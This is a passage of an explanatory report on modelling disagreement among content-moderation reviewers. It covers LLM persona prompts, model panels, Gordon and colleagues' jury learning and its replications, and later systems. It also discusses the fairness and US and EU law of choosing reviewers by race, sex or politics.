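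Occhipinti and colleagues found that nearly every profile raised the models' ratings. This made the ratings less accurate for offensiveness but more accurate for politeness, which the models had underrated. Only 5 of 11 profiles moved the politeness ratings in the direction that the group actually differed. A developer who tested only politeness could easily conclude that the method works.

The instructed models also understate how much ratings vary within a group. Their predictions averaged 0.27 on a measure of spread that runs from 0 (all probability on one rating) to 1 (an even split). In one example, four women rated a profane comment about abortion laws. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. Llama 70B, answering as a woman, put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and almost none on "very offensive". Four people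 are too few to show how women in general would rate the comment, but the model's probabilities imply that nearly all women would agree.

Texts in this study had about six ratings each, so a group's ratings of one text often came from one or two people. Single comparisons are therefore unreliable, but the instruction's measured effect is an average over thousands of them. The strongest closed models might do better, although within the range tested, larger models matched people more closely overall but were no better at adopting a group's view.

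### Panels of several models

Asking several different models may give a developer less variety than asking several people. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models what share of people would agree with each of 400 everyday rules of conduct, and compared their answers with those of 100 Americans. The models agreed with each other more than the people did, though neither group agreed much. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.11 to 0.16 for the models, depending on the prompt, and −0.03 for the people.

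The models' answers tended to be closest to those of the same few groups. Nine of the 11 models gave answers closest to those of people aged 18 to 29, and all 11 were closest to people who had never married and had no children. Income varied more, with eight models closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000 and three closest to those earning under $30,000. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers recorded only which group came closest, so small differences could have decided some of these results.

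Some of the disagreement between models also reflects the wording of the prompt more than opinions. When Galarnyk and colleagues added descriptions of the answer options to the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's average distance from people's most common answer rose from about 0.8 to 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 4. That increase was larger than the differences among all 11 models with the original prompt, where the averages ranged from about 0.6 to 1.8.

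Oesterling and colleagues found that pairs of language models disagreed on 10% to 20% of safety labels, even within one company's family of models. This could look like healthy variety on a panel, but it helps only if the models disagree where people do. As with human reviewers, shared errors limit what a larger panel can add. When the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the average of n models is as informative as

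n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, which is an invented figure, 11 models are worth 1.8, and no number of models is worth more than two. A developer can estimate the real correlation by having members of the relevant group label a few hundred items and checking how often the models miss the same ones.

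## What happens when a developer chooses the jury a classifier imitates?

Once a model can predict how each reviewer would judge a new comment, a developer can change the panel without collecting new labels. Gordon, Patel and colleagues built a tool for this in *Jury Learning* (2022). The developer says what kinds of people should sit on a jury, and the classifier imitates that jury's verdict. *Who Decides?* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the example of a moderator of a forum for parents, who might ask for a twelve-person jury with six women and eight parents.

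### From twelve seats to a verdict

Gordon and colleagues used the survey by Kumar and colleagues, in which 17,280 people rated comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Their system reaches a verdict in five steps:

1. The developer describes who may fill each of the twelve seats. A description can be one trait ("Black"), several ("Black LGBTQ+ woman") or one particular reviewer.
2. The system draws reviewers at random who fit the descriptions, and repeats the draw until it has 100 juries.
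3. A model predicts the rating each juror would give the comment.
4. The system averages the twelve predicted ratings in each jury.
5. It takes the median of the 100 averages. The comment counts as toxic if the median is at least 1, the rating for "slightly toxic".

The median keeps a few unusual juries, or large errors in predicting a few jurors' judgments, from determining the outcome. It doesn't help if the model's predictions for most jurors are wrong in the same direction.

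Drawing 100 juries also removes most of the luck in who gets a seat. If the developer fills the seats from two groups, A and B, the verdict ends up close to

(A's seats × A's average predicted rating + B's seats × B's average predicted rating) ÷ 12

So the seats work as group weights. In the ten-reviewer example, the targeted group needed 57% of the weight for the label to reach one half. On a twelve-person jury, that rounds up to seven seats.

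The developer also has to choose a rule for combining the ratings. The rule here counts a comment as toxic if its average rating is at least 1, so a minority of jurors can determine the label. If three jurors rate a comment 4 and nine rate it 0, the average is exactly 1 and the comment counts as toxic. With Kumar and colleagues' threshold of 2 ("moderately toxic"), six of the twelve jurors would have to rate the comment 4 if the other six rated it 0.

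The system also reports how the 100 juries split, for example 85 for "toxic" and 15 against. This split probably overstates how much real juries would agree. Training minimises squared error, which pulls predictions towards the average, so predicted jurors differ less than real ones. Suppose real ratings of a comment average 1.2, with a standard deviation of 1.2. About 72% of real juries would then call it toxic. If the model captured half of the variance between jurors, the system would report 79%.

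### Predicting each juror's rating

The model uses BERTweet, a language model pretrained on tweets, to turn the comment into a list of numbers. A Deep & Cross Network, a design from recommender systems, then combines this list with one that represents the juror and others that represent the juror's groups. The group lists let the model use other members' ratings when a juror has given few, and the juror's own list represents how that person differs from the groups.

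A film service can usually see how other viewers rated a film before recommending it. A new comment has no ratings, so the model has to rely on the text and on how each juror rated similar comments.

The network's cross layers each compute

new x = x₀ × (Wx + b) + x

where x₀ is all the lists joined end to end, x is the previous layer's output, W and b are learned, and × multiplies two lists entry by entry. The multiplication lets a juror's effect depend on the text, which AART's simple sum can't do with a linear classifier. Even so, 20 ratings per person may be too few to learn how someone's standards vary from topic to topic.

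### How many seats would change the verdict?

A developer can also ask for a counterfactual jury, the jury that would reverse a decision with the smallest change in composition. Suppose the model predicts that a comment would get an average rating of 0.6 from group A and 1.5 from group B, and the comment counts as toxic if the jury's average is above 1.

| Seats for A | Seats for B | Jury's average | Verdict |
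|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.90 | Not toxic |
| 7 | 5 | 0.975 | Not toxic |
| 6 | 6 | 1.05 | Toxic |

Each seat that moves from A to B raises the average by (1.5 − 0.6)/12, or 0.075, so two seats flip the verdict.

With more groups there are many possible swaps, and the system picks the one that minimises

sum over groups of (old number of seats − new number of seats)²

while keeping twelve seats and crossing the threshold. Because of the squares, it prefers to spread a change out. Moving two seats from A to B costs 2² + 2² = 8. Moving one seat from A to B and another from C to D costs only 4, although both changes replace two jurors. A developer who wants to know which single group the verdict depends on may therefore get an answer that involves several.

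Small errors can also change the answer. If group B's real average is 1.4 instead of 1.5, the six–six jury averages exactly 1.0, so the comment stays up and the developer would need a third seat to remove it.

### Juries that change with the topic

A developer can change the jury from comment to comment. In one example, Gordon and colleagues fix six seats, filling the other six with women if a tweet contains "#metoo" and with Black jurors if it contains "#blm". In another, a news site gives four of twelve seats to women when an article is about women's rights.

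This makes the label depend partly on whatever detects the topic. Suppose the fixed seats go to four people from A and two from B, the two groups in the counterfactual example. If the system detects that a comment concerns group B, it gives B the other six seats, and the jury's average is 1.20. If it misses the topic and fills those seats in the usual proportions, the jury has eight people from A and four from B, and the average is 0.90. In this example, removing the hashtag changes the insult's label from toxic to acceptable. People who write abuse can easily leave out a hashtag, so a developer would need to test the topic detector on insults that never name their target.

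*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) applies a similar idea to panels of language models, choosing for each text a new panel of models that are likely to judge it reliably. On datasets of summaries that three people had scored, the panel rarely tracked the average human score better than the best of the three did, but it consistently did better than the weaker ones. The comparison favours the people because each person's own score makes up a third of that average.

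### How accurate are the predicted jurors?

Gordon and colleagues tested the model on 24,545 ratings of 5,000 comments that it hadn't seen in training. They measured mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between predicted and actual ratings.

| Model | What it uses | MAE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | Text | 0.90 |
| Jury model without identities | Text and group traits | 0.81 |
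| Full jury model | Text, group traits and individual identity | 0.61 |

Group traits reduced the error by 0.09, and individual identity reduced it by another 0.20. The researchers didn't train a model on identity without group traits, so the traits may add nothing once the model is given the juror's identity, as *Beyond Demographics* found on other data.

The full model's errors were also more even across groups. The standard classifier's error was 1.12 for Black reviewers, compared with 0.87 for White and Hispanic reviewers and 0.83 for Asian reviewers. The full model's errors for the four groups ranged from 0.57 to 0.65. A predicted jury would therefore represent Black reviewers' opinions much more accurately than the standard classifier does.

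These results are less encouraging for jury seats defined by group. Most of what the model learned about people concerns individuals, but a developer who asks for "a Black juror" gets a random one, and over 100 draws the differences between individuals largely cancel out. That leaves the group's average, about which the model had less to learn. If two groups' averages differ by 0.2 on a comment, replacing a jury drawn entirely from one group with one drawn entirely from the other moves the verdict by only 0.2. Naming twelve unusually strict individuals could move it much further. Zhang and Çöltekin's case for combining traits would favour narrower seat descriptions, but these soon leave few people to choose from. The test data included only 54 conservative Hispanic men.

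The most useful test for group-based seats would compare a group's predicted average rating with its actual average. This requires many ratings per group on each comment, but most comments in this dataset had five ratings in total. The chatbot conversations in DICES would suit this test better because more than 20 Black and more than 20 White reviewers rated each one.

### How accurate is a predicted jury?

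A jury's average rating is easier to predict than one person's rating because the errors in predicting different jurors partly cancel. For 550 panels of ten people who had all rated the same comment, the average of the ten predictions was off by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier.

If the errors about individuals were independent, averaging ten of them would reduce the error from 0.61 to about 0.19. The figure of 0.27 implies that the model makes some of the same mistakes about everyone, probably because it misreads the comment. By the same calculation, a twelve-person jury would have an error of about 0.26, and even a very large jury would not get below about 0.20. In the counterfactual example, moving two seats changed the average by only 0.15. Errors that affect both groups equally don't change the difference between two juries' averages, but they can put either average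 on the wrong side of the threshold.

The comparison with 0.41 also makes jury learning look slightly better than it is, because the jury model received the identities of the ten people on each panel and the standard classifier didn't. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of 1.1, the average of ten random people typically differs from the average of the whole pool by 0.28. A classifier that predicted the pool's average perfectly would still show an error of 0.28 on this test. Information about who is on the panel is useful when a developer wants to imitate ten particular people, but it matters much less when the seats go to random members of a group. The panels also consisted of whoever happened to rate the comments, so the test doesn't measure how well the model predicts a jury that a developer has composed.

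### Attempts to repeat the result

In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) also reached an error of 0.61 on the same dataset. They used OpenAI models to turn the comment and a description of the reviewer into numbers, then trained a small network on those numbers.

| What the network uses | MAE, larger OpenAI model | MAE, smaller OpenAI model |
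|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Text and demographics | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Text and the reviewer's past ratings | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Text, past ratings and survey answers | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| All of these | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Past ratings helped more than demographics, which matches the original result. The text-only errors are also much lower than the 0.90 that Gordon and colleagues reported for their standard classifier. The test sets may differ, but it looks as if modeling the text better, without any information about the reviewer, could have produced about half of the improvement from 0.90 to 0.61.

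The 0.61 may be partly due to chance. Adding demographics to everything else cut the error by 0.08 with the larger model, but by only 0.01 with the smaller one and with two chatbots that the team prompted directly. Adding survey answers to past ratings made the larger model worse, which also suggests that single figures in this table can be off by a few hundredths.

Jaggi and colleagues also tried a design closer to jury learning. It joins a learned list of numbers representing each reviewer to the list representing the text. Its best error was 0.79, barely lower than the 0.81 of an ordinary model given the same information.

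Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, rebuilt jury learning with a newer language model and tested it on five datasets. It was often among the second-best methods but did much worse on the toxicity dataset, where Gordon and colleagues had succeeded. One likely reason is that only 40% of that dataset's reviewers overlapped between training and test data, compared with 85% to 92% for the other datasets. Xu and colleagues gave every unfamiliar reviewer the same default list of numbers, so the model couldn't use those reviewers' individual identities, its best source of information. In Gordon and colleagues' test, almost every reviewer had probably rated training comments too.

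Jury learning draws its jurors from the dataset, so unfamiliar reviewers aren't a problem for the verdict itself. But the "parents" on a parenting forum's jury are then crowdworkers who have children and once took a survey, rather than members of the forum.

### Which juries did moderators choose?

Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 people who moderate communities on Discord, Reddit or Twitch and paid each $40 for a survey of 30 to 45 minutes. The moderators read a description of a made-up social media site and a sample of comments, then filled the twelve seats of a jury by gender, race and politics. Two moderators had chosen "Other" to mean "anyone", so the researchers analysed the juries of the remaining 16.

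The reviewers behind the original labels were 74% White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the proportion of non-White people, or about nine of the twelve seats. They also had 31.5 times the proportion of non-binary people, which implies that very few non-binary people took the original survey. If the moderators gave them two seats on average, non-binary people made up about 0.5% of the original reviewers, or roughly 90 people, and their opinions would carry about a sixth of the weight in the verdicts.

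Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten said they gave priority to the groups that the sample comments targeted. These reasons are sensible, but the form's design may also have increased the share of non-White jurors. It listed seven racial categories, and someone who spreads twelve seats evenly across them gives 86% of the seats to non-White jurors. Moderators might have chosen quite different juries if the form had started with the site's actual membership and asked for changes.

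The moderators also had nothing at stake. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that they helped develop the classifier but took no part in its individual decisions. They never had to run a community with the jury they chose or respond to a user whose comment it removed.

### How much did the juries change?

The researchers ran each moderator's jury on the test comments and compared its verdicts with the standard classifier's. On average, 13.6% of decisions changed. Gordon called that "a lot of different decisions", which would be true on a busy site.

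But the comparison changes the model as well as the jury. The standard classifier reads only the text, while the jury model also uses identities and takes a median over 100 panels. Two models can easily disagree about comments near the threshold. The share of decisions that change is roughly

share of comments per point of the scale, near the threshold × average gap between the two models' scores

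Suppose 5% of comments score between 0.95 and 1.05, a density of 0.5 per point, and the models' scores differ by 0.25 on average. Then about 12.5% of decisions (0.5 × 0.25) would change even if both models represented the same people.

The comparison lacks a control jury with the same composition as the dataset's annotators, including 74% White jurors, run through the same jury model. Comparing that jury with the standard classifier would show the effect of the model, and comparing it with the moderators' juries would show the effect of composition. Retraining the jury model a few times with the composition unchanged would show how many decisions change by chance.

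Gordon and colleagues also found that the comments whose verdicts changed were more divisive. Pairs of reviewers disagreed about them 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest. This doesn't settle the matter either, because divisive comments tend to score near the threshold, where any change of model could flip their verdicts.

There is better evidence that the moderators chose jurors whose views the standard classifier predicts poorly. Its error was 1.05 for those jurors, compared with 0.90 for reviewers in general. The jury model's error for the same jurors was 0.62. It remains unclear how many verdicts depended on the moderators' choice of jurors.

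Gordon estimated in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford AI researchers develop new algorithm for more inclusive content moderation* (2022) that about 40% of labels would flip if different random reviewers relabelled such a dataset. That seems too high for majority votes on this one. Two random individuals disagree 35.9% of the time about whether a comment rates at least 1, and majorities of five agree with each other more often than individuals do. If opinion is spread fairly evenly, from comments nobody flags to comments everybody flags, two random panels of five would disagree on a little over a fifth of comments. A trained classifier smooths out much of that noise, so its decisions should change less.

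*Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026) provides a closer comparison, on the safety of chatbot conversations. The researchers kept the same reviewers and the same number of judgments per person and per item, and changed only who judged which items. Models trained on six ordinary assignments disagreed with one another on 0.2% to 13.3% of decisions, depending on the experiment. In the most variable case, changing who judged which items changed almost as many decisions as the moderators' juries did.

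The same researchers also used reviewers' past behaviour to decide who labelled which items, aiming to make the model flag more. The flagging rate rose in all four experiments, though one of the increases could easily have been chance. Whoever assigns the items can therefore shift a classifier without changing the reviewer pool or altering any honest label, and a published list of jury seats wouldn't reveal it.

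### Jurors who give opinions and jurors who apply a rule

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects to the word "jury" for methods of this kind because a court asks jurors what the law allows them to conclude, while these methods add up what people prefer. Gordon and colleagues accept that the metaphor is loose. Their jurors never discuss a case, and one developer can choose all of them, whereas in an American court both sides argue over who serves on the jury.

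The ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected are personal opinions, so a jury built from them can't enforce a site's written policy. A developer who wants to enforce that policy needs jurors who have applied it.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) classes jury learning as an appeal to authority. On this reading, the jurors' answers count because the jurors are entitled to decide, not because their answers are evidence of a further truth. This makes prediction errors more serious. Mispredicting a juror's answer is excusable if the goal is a correct label and the label is still correct, but it removes the justification for a label that rests on the juror's authority.

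### Later systems

In October 2022, the Stanford team hoped to bring jury learning to Reddit and Discord. It is unclear whether any platform has used it to remove comments. Most of the systems that followed are research prototypes, and several use the predicted jurors for a different purpose.

In *Cura* (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023), a community names members as curators, and a model predicts whether each would upvote a new post. If it predicts enough upvotes, the post appears in the main feed. Otherwise the post stays in a less visible area. The model updates its predictions as other members vote, so it uses those votes as well as the text. On Reddit data it predicted curators' votes with 82% accuracy, compared with 66% for following the majority. Participants in an experiment could tell which group had curated a feed, which is direct evidence that changing the curators changes the feed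 in a way users notice. Naming individuals also avoids the weakness of group-based seats, because the model imitates people whose votes it has data on.

*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that leaves moderation decisions to people. It predicts how each member of a moderation team would decide a case, and uses the predictions to recommend which cases should go to a panel. On the toxicity dataset, sending about 30% of cases to panels made decisions nearly as consistent as sending all of them. The researchers then had 34 crowdworkers apply a rule against rudeness from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. With about 100 training judgments per person, the system had to send 60% of cases to panels to get the same benefit.

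Koshy and colleagues wanted consistent decisions, and the method that worked best picks cases for review where the first moderator's decision differs from the predicted majority. Picking the most divisive cases did little to improve consistency, because a few extra votes on an evenly split case are as likely to land on one side as the other. Under the best method, a moderator with unusual standards would face review more often than colleagues and usually be overruled. The same kind of prediction can also be used to put dissenters on a jury.

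For chatbots, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, propose scoring a model's answers with a predicted jury. The developer picks the jurors and also a welfare function, which combines their scores j₁ to jₙ into one:

welfare = ((j₁^(1−α) + … + jₙ^(1−α)) ÷ n)^(1/(1−α))

The setting α controls how much the least satisfied jurors count. Suppose eleven of twelve jurors rate one answer 0.9 and the twelfth rates it 0.1, while all twelve rate a second answer 0.7.

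| α | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 1 (the formula's limit, the geometric mean) | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Infinity (only the unhappiest juror counts) | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The same jury prefers the first answer at α = 1 and the second at α = 2. Sorensen and colleagues caution that predicting each juror may take a lot of data and that one person's 0.7 may not mean the same as another's.

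*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reduces the amount of data each juror needs. It learns a small set of scoring functions V₁ to V_K that everyone shares, and describes juror n only by a set of weights:

juror n's score = wₙ₁V₁ + … + wₙ_K V_K

The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, so a few comparisons from a new juror may be enough to estimate them. But this restriction also means that a juror's predicted score can never fall outside the range of the shared functions' scores. If a developer adds a juror who dislikes an answer that all of those functions rate highly, the model will still predict that the juror approves of it.

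## Is it fair, and lawful, to choose reviewers by identity?

A developer who can choose jurors by identity, such as women, Black people or conservatives, still needs a reason to prefer one jury to another. Four reasons are common, and they assume different purposes for labels.

| Ground for choosing | What it takes for granted | A task it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror a population | Everyone's opinion counts equally | Setting a community's norms |
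| Give groups equal seats | Every group counts equally, whatever its size | Questions on which the largest group would always win |
| Give priority to people the content targets | They know more about the harm, or have more at stake | Judging slurs and harassment |
| Choose people who know a written policy | The policy settles the answer | Enforcing a site's rules |

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, place choices of reviewers on a spectrum from "democratic" to "expert-driven". Medical labels have to come from people with medical training, while every member of a community has a claim to a say in its norms. They also count lived experience as a kind of expertise, so choosing the targets of abuse as reviewers falls nearer the expert end. They advise developers to choose a point on the spectrum openly, since using a majority vote by default is also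 a choice.

People often hold several of these reasons at once. When Gordon and colleagues asked 16 moderators why some groups should have more of a voice, seven cited a group's experience or knowledge of the issues, and six cited marginalisation or past harm. The two reasons need separate defences. Evidence about accuracy could refute the claim that a group knows more, but the claim that developers have ignored a group for too long is about justice, and it would stand even if the group's members judged comments exactly as everyone else does.

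### Small groups on random panels

A random panel mirrors the population only on average. If a group makes up 1% of the pool, a random panel of twelve has no member of it 89% of the time (0.99¹²). A panel would need about 300 people to have a 95% chance of including a member, and each member would have only 1/300 of the vote. Drawing many small panels doesn't help either. Jury learning draws 100 random juries and takes the median of their averages. About 11 of those juries would include a member of the group, and the median would hardly move whatever those members thought.

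Reserving one seat in twelve for the group gives it 8% of the vote. This is far from equal voting, because each member of the group counts about nine times as much as each person outside it.

The effect of a reserved seat depends on the rule for combining judgments. If the jury averages ratings from 0 to 4, a juror who rates a comment 4 instead of 0 raises the average by a third of a point, enough to decide many borderline cases. Under a majority vote, one juror matters only when exactly six of the other eleven flag the comment. If those eleven flag it at the outsiders' rate in the ten-reviewer example, one in six, that happens about 0.4% of the time, so a developer who reserves a seat but keeps majority vote changes hardly any verdicts.

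Giving each group equal seats goes further, and makes the result depend on how the groups are listed. A developer who lists East Asian and South Asian people separately doubles the seats that Asian people get. Munir and colleagues criticise datasets that reduce identity to binary or coarse racial categories. A finer list would describe people better, but splitting a group would also give its members more votes.

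### The case for choosing by identity

One argument for choosing reviewers by identity is that every pool already has a demographic makeup, whether or not anyone chose it. Fleisig and colleagues note that American workers on Mechanical Turk are younger and more often White than the country as a whole, and they cite a finding that combined labels agree disproportionately with White reviewers. This argument supports matching each group's share of the pool to its share of the population, but not overrepresenting any group.

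The other argument is that experience gives people knowledge. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academics, plausibly because the members understood the slang better. Munir and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own race. This is weaker support, because those reviewers may recognise more coded insults or may just have a lower threshold for flagging. Members don't always see more harm, either. In posts about some of the groups that Suvarna and colleagues studied, outsiders saw harm more often than members did.

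In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) give the argument from knowledge a philosophical basis. They call it "perspectival homogenization" when a step in building an AI system unjustifiably suppresses relevant disagreement. A majority vote can remove a minority's view, averaging only weakens it, and recruitment can do either before labeling begins. They want each team to check its own step, partly because the people who collect labels seldom see how those labels affect the finished classifier.

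Their account of whose disagreement is relevant draws on standpoint theory, a view from feminist philosophy that what people are in a position to know depends on their social situation. A standpoint is a set of concepts and skills that people achieve by reflecting together on a form of oppression and resisting it. People who have achieved a standpoint often understand that oppression better than others do.

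Belonging to a group is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for having its standpoint, which is a problem for assigning jury seats by identity. A Black reviewer may never have had the chance to develop the relevant expertise, while an outsider may have gained it by working closely with the group. A developer who recruits more people from the right demographic can therefore still miss this knowledge and be falsely confident about inclusion. Fazelpour and Fleisher instead recommend partnerships with community leaders, civil society organisations and advocacy groups.

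Recruiting reviewers through advocacy groups would probably bring in more knowledge, but it would also select for people committed to the group's cause. Leaders of these groups may call a comment racist more readily than other members do. *Annotators with Attitudes* found that reviewers' beliefs about race predicted their ratings far better than their own race did. A developer therefore can't easily tell whether a recruit's judgment is better informed or just stricter.

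Asking reviewers for their reasons would help, as Fazelpour and Fleisher also suggest. A reviewer who explains that a phrase is a coded threat gives the others something to check. Discussion has other benefits over separate votes, since people who expect disagreement prepare more carefully and share more of what they know. Fazelpour and Fleisher add that social differences between reviewers may matter little on routine tasks.

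### A person is not a delegation

Reserving a jury seat for a Black reviewer seems to assume that Black people think alike, which is the ecological fallacy. Members of a group often disagree with each other nearly as much as with anyone else, although *P1SCO* (2026), a study of how people label social interactions, found more agreement within demographic groups than overall. Gordon and colleagues reply that their model predicts each individual's judgments, and that their interface shows where each juror falls within the spread of their group. This answers the objection that the system treats a group as having one opinion, but it leaves open whether group-based seats change many verdicts.

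Reserving only one seat for a group also makes one person represent the whole group. If 75% of the group's members would flag a comment, one member chosen at random will clear it 25% of the time, while a majority of five members will clear it only 10% of the time. The developer can recruit five people and split one seat's weight among them, so that the group's influence doesn't depend on one person's judgment. Jury learning does something similar by redrawing its juries 100 times.

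Reserved seats also increase how much abuse a small group has to read. Suppose a pool of 1,000 reviewers includes ten members of the targeted group, and the project wants twelve judgments on each of 10,000 comments. If every panel must include a member, those ten people read 1,000 comments each, while everyone else reads about 111. Members read nine times as many comments as other reviewers, the same ratio as for votes, because each vote requires a judgment. Limiting the reserved seats to comments about the group reduces how many comments its members read, but those comments are the ones most likely to hurt them.

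Fleisig and colleagues warn that this may be an undue burden, especially if the group gets no better service in return. They suggest methods that learn from less data. Higher pay, a cap on each person's workload and the right to skip items would also help. Using a model to predict jurors' votes reduces the reading further, but people have no say in the votes predicted for them, and the developer may never pay for those votes.

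A developer who wants a varied jury also has to know reviewers' race, politics or sexuality. Gordon and colleagues warn that an attacker could link these records to other data and identify people. The model adds another risk because it is built to predict what a particular person would say about comments they never saw, including comments about politics or religion. Fleisig and colleagues describe a trade-off between richer data and the privacy of group members. Some of the privacy risk is avoidable, since a company can publish how many seats each group has without publishing anyone's profile.

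### Choosing a jury for its verdict

Three of the moderators in Gordon and colleagues' study gave groups more or less representation depending on how likely they were to agree with other groups about which content was toxic. Six expected their jury to rate more comments toxic. A developer could go further and use the counterfactual tool to find a jury that gives the verdict they want.

Any choice of jury affects the verdicts, so the effect alone doesn't prove that someone rigged the jury. The important question is whether the developer had a reason for the choice before seeing the verdicts. A developer can record the jury's composition and the reason for it before looking at any predictions, then keep to it even when a result is unwelcome. Gordon and colleagues want organisations to publish their juries' composition and offer a public copy of the tool, so that outsiders can see how other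 juries would have decided. That wouldn't stop a developer from trying many juries in private first, but the developer would have to defend the one it chose.

### Fair panels and fair errors

Gordon and colleagues claim only that their process can be fair. They don't guarantee fair outcomes, and either kind of fairness can exist without the other. Research on algorithmic fairness usually examines outcomes, such as whether a classifier flags harmless comments equally often for different groups of writers.

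A balanced panel might not have stopped Jigsaw's early classifier from treating "gay" as an insult, because that error came from the choice of training comments.

Equal error rates can likewise hide an unrepresentative panel, because the panel's labels decide what counts as an error. Suppose a classifier flags 100 of 1,000 posts by Black writers and 100 of 1,000 by White writers. An all-White panel calls 900 posts in each set harmless, and the classifier has flagged 45 of them in each, so it wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts from both groups. A panel that includes Black reviewers then decides that another 30 of the flagged posts by Black writers are friendly uses of a reclaimed slur. The classifier has now wrongly flagged 75 of 930 harmless posts by Black writers, or 8%, and still 5% for White writers. Nobody changed the classifier. (The numbers are invented.)

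A fairness check depends on which reviewers were chosen. Xu and Jurgens note that most fairness evaluations in this field describe differences without stating which ones are wrong. For instance, it isn't obvious that a model should predict every group of reviewers equally accurately. Gordon and colleagues point out that a jury of racist jurors produces a racist model, and predicting those jurors accurately wouldn't make the result fair to the people they insult.

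### Which laws apply

Lawmakers and judges developed the relevant rules for courtrooms, hiring and data protection, mostly without labelling in mind.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Bearing on the choice of reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| *Batson v. Kentucky* | Prosecutors in US criminal trials | Analogy only |
| Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Employers with 15 or more employees | Direct, if the reviewers are employees |
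| Section 1981 of US civil rights law | Anyone who makes contracts | Direct for race, including freelance work |
| Article 9 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law | Organisations that process personal data under EU law | Direct, if they record traits such as ethnicity |
| Article 10 of the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Direct for how they manage labelling, with no required mix of reviewers |
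| Article 4a of the EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Permission to use sensitive data against bias, under strict conditions |

### Striking jurors by race

Each side in a US trial may remove any number of potential jurors for a stated reason such as bias, and a limited number without giving a reason (U.S. Courts, *Facts and Case Summary*). In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986, full text on Justia), a prosecutor used strikes that required no reason to remove all four Black people from the pool of potential jurors, and an all-White jury convicted a Black defendant. The Supreme Court held that a prosecutor may not strike jurors because of their race, or on the assumption that Black jurors as a group can't judge a Black defendant impartially. Such strikes wrong the excluded juror as well as the defendant. A defendant has a right to a jury chosen by nondiscriminatory criteria, but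 not to one that includes people of his own race.

Supporters and critics of identity-based juries can both use the case. It supports the view that shutting a group out damages public confidence in the verdicts. But the Court also refused to infer a juror's likely verdict from their race, and a developer makes much the same inference when reserving a seat for Black reviewers because they may see racism that others miss. A judge might remove a juror who had suffered the crime on trial, whereas a developer who gives priority to targeted people treats that kind of experience as a qualification.

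The analogy to jury selection has no legal force for a private company. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection binds governments, and the Supreme Court's later extension of the jury rule to private parties in civil trials applies only in court. A public agency that chose its reviewers by race could face a challenge under the same guarantee.

Gordon and colleagues suggest that people affected by a classifier could contest its jury in a similar way. *Batson*'s procedure may suit the removal of careless reviewers even better. The defendant first presents facts suggesting that the prosecutor struck jurors because of their race. The prosecutor must then give a neutral reason, and an assurance of good faith isn't enough. If a screening test removed a much larger share of one group, a developer could likewise have to show that the test had removed reviewers for carelessness, not for applying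 a different standard.

### Hiring reviewers in the United States

Title VII forbids employers to refuse someone a job because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban on sex discrimination also protects gay and transgender workers. The statute makes an exception where religion, sex or national origin is a genuine requirement of the job, but not where race is. An employer that hired only Black reviewers because it valued their experience would therefore find that policy hard to defend, even if its motives were good.

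Many reviewers are freelancers, whom Title VII doesn't protect. Section 1981 does protect them, and it gives people the same right to make contracts regardless of race, but it doesn't prohibit discrimination by sex or religion.

In *Ferrill v. Parker Group* (1999), a federal appeals court held a company liable under Section 1981 for assigning Black callers to Black voters and White callers to White voters when it made get-out-the-vote calls. The court did so even though the company had acted on a belief about which calls would work and not out of hostility. The labelling case is similar, because a developer who assigns comments about Black people to Black reviewers also acts on a belief about whose work will be better.

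A court might still see labelling differently. A project that asks for opinions resembles a poll, and pollsters fill quotas by race and sex and often pay respondents. But a project that pays the same people for thousands of judgments looks more like an employer. It is unclear whether any court or regulator has considered the question for reviewers.

A developer can lower the risk by separating the decision to hire reviewers from the decision about how much weight to give their judgments. If the job is open to everyone and reviewers can choose to state their identity after they are hired, the developer can give some judgments more weight without refusing anyone paid work because of race. Jury learning already allows this, because it fills the seats on its jury with predictions of how people who have already labelled data would judge a new item. Weighting can't supply the views of a group from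 which nobody applied, but advertising through community organisations can attract a wider range of applicants.

The developer could also hire by knowledge, for example with a test on coded insults that anyone may take. This fits Fazelpour and Fleisher's point that outsiders can acquire a standpoint. The test would need to be clearly related to the work, because even a neutral test can break US employment law if it excludes far more people from one group.

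### Recording identity in Europe

Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data. *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists these categories, which include racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health, and sex life or sexual orientation, but not age or gender. A project therefore needs an exception to record which reviewers are Black, conservative or gay, but not to record only their age and gender.

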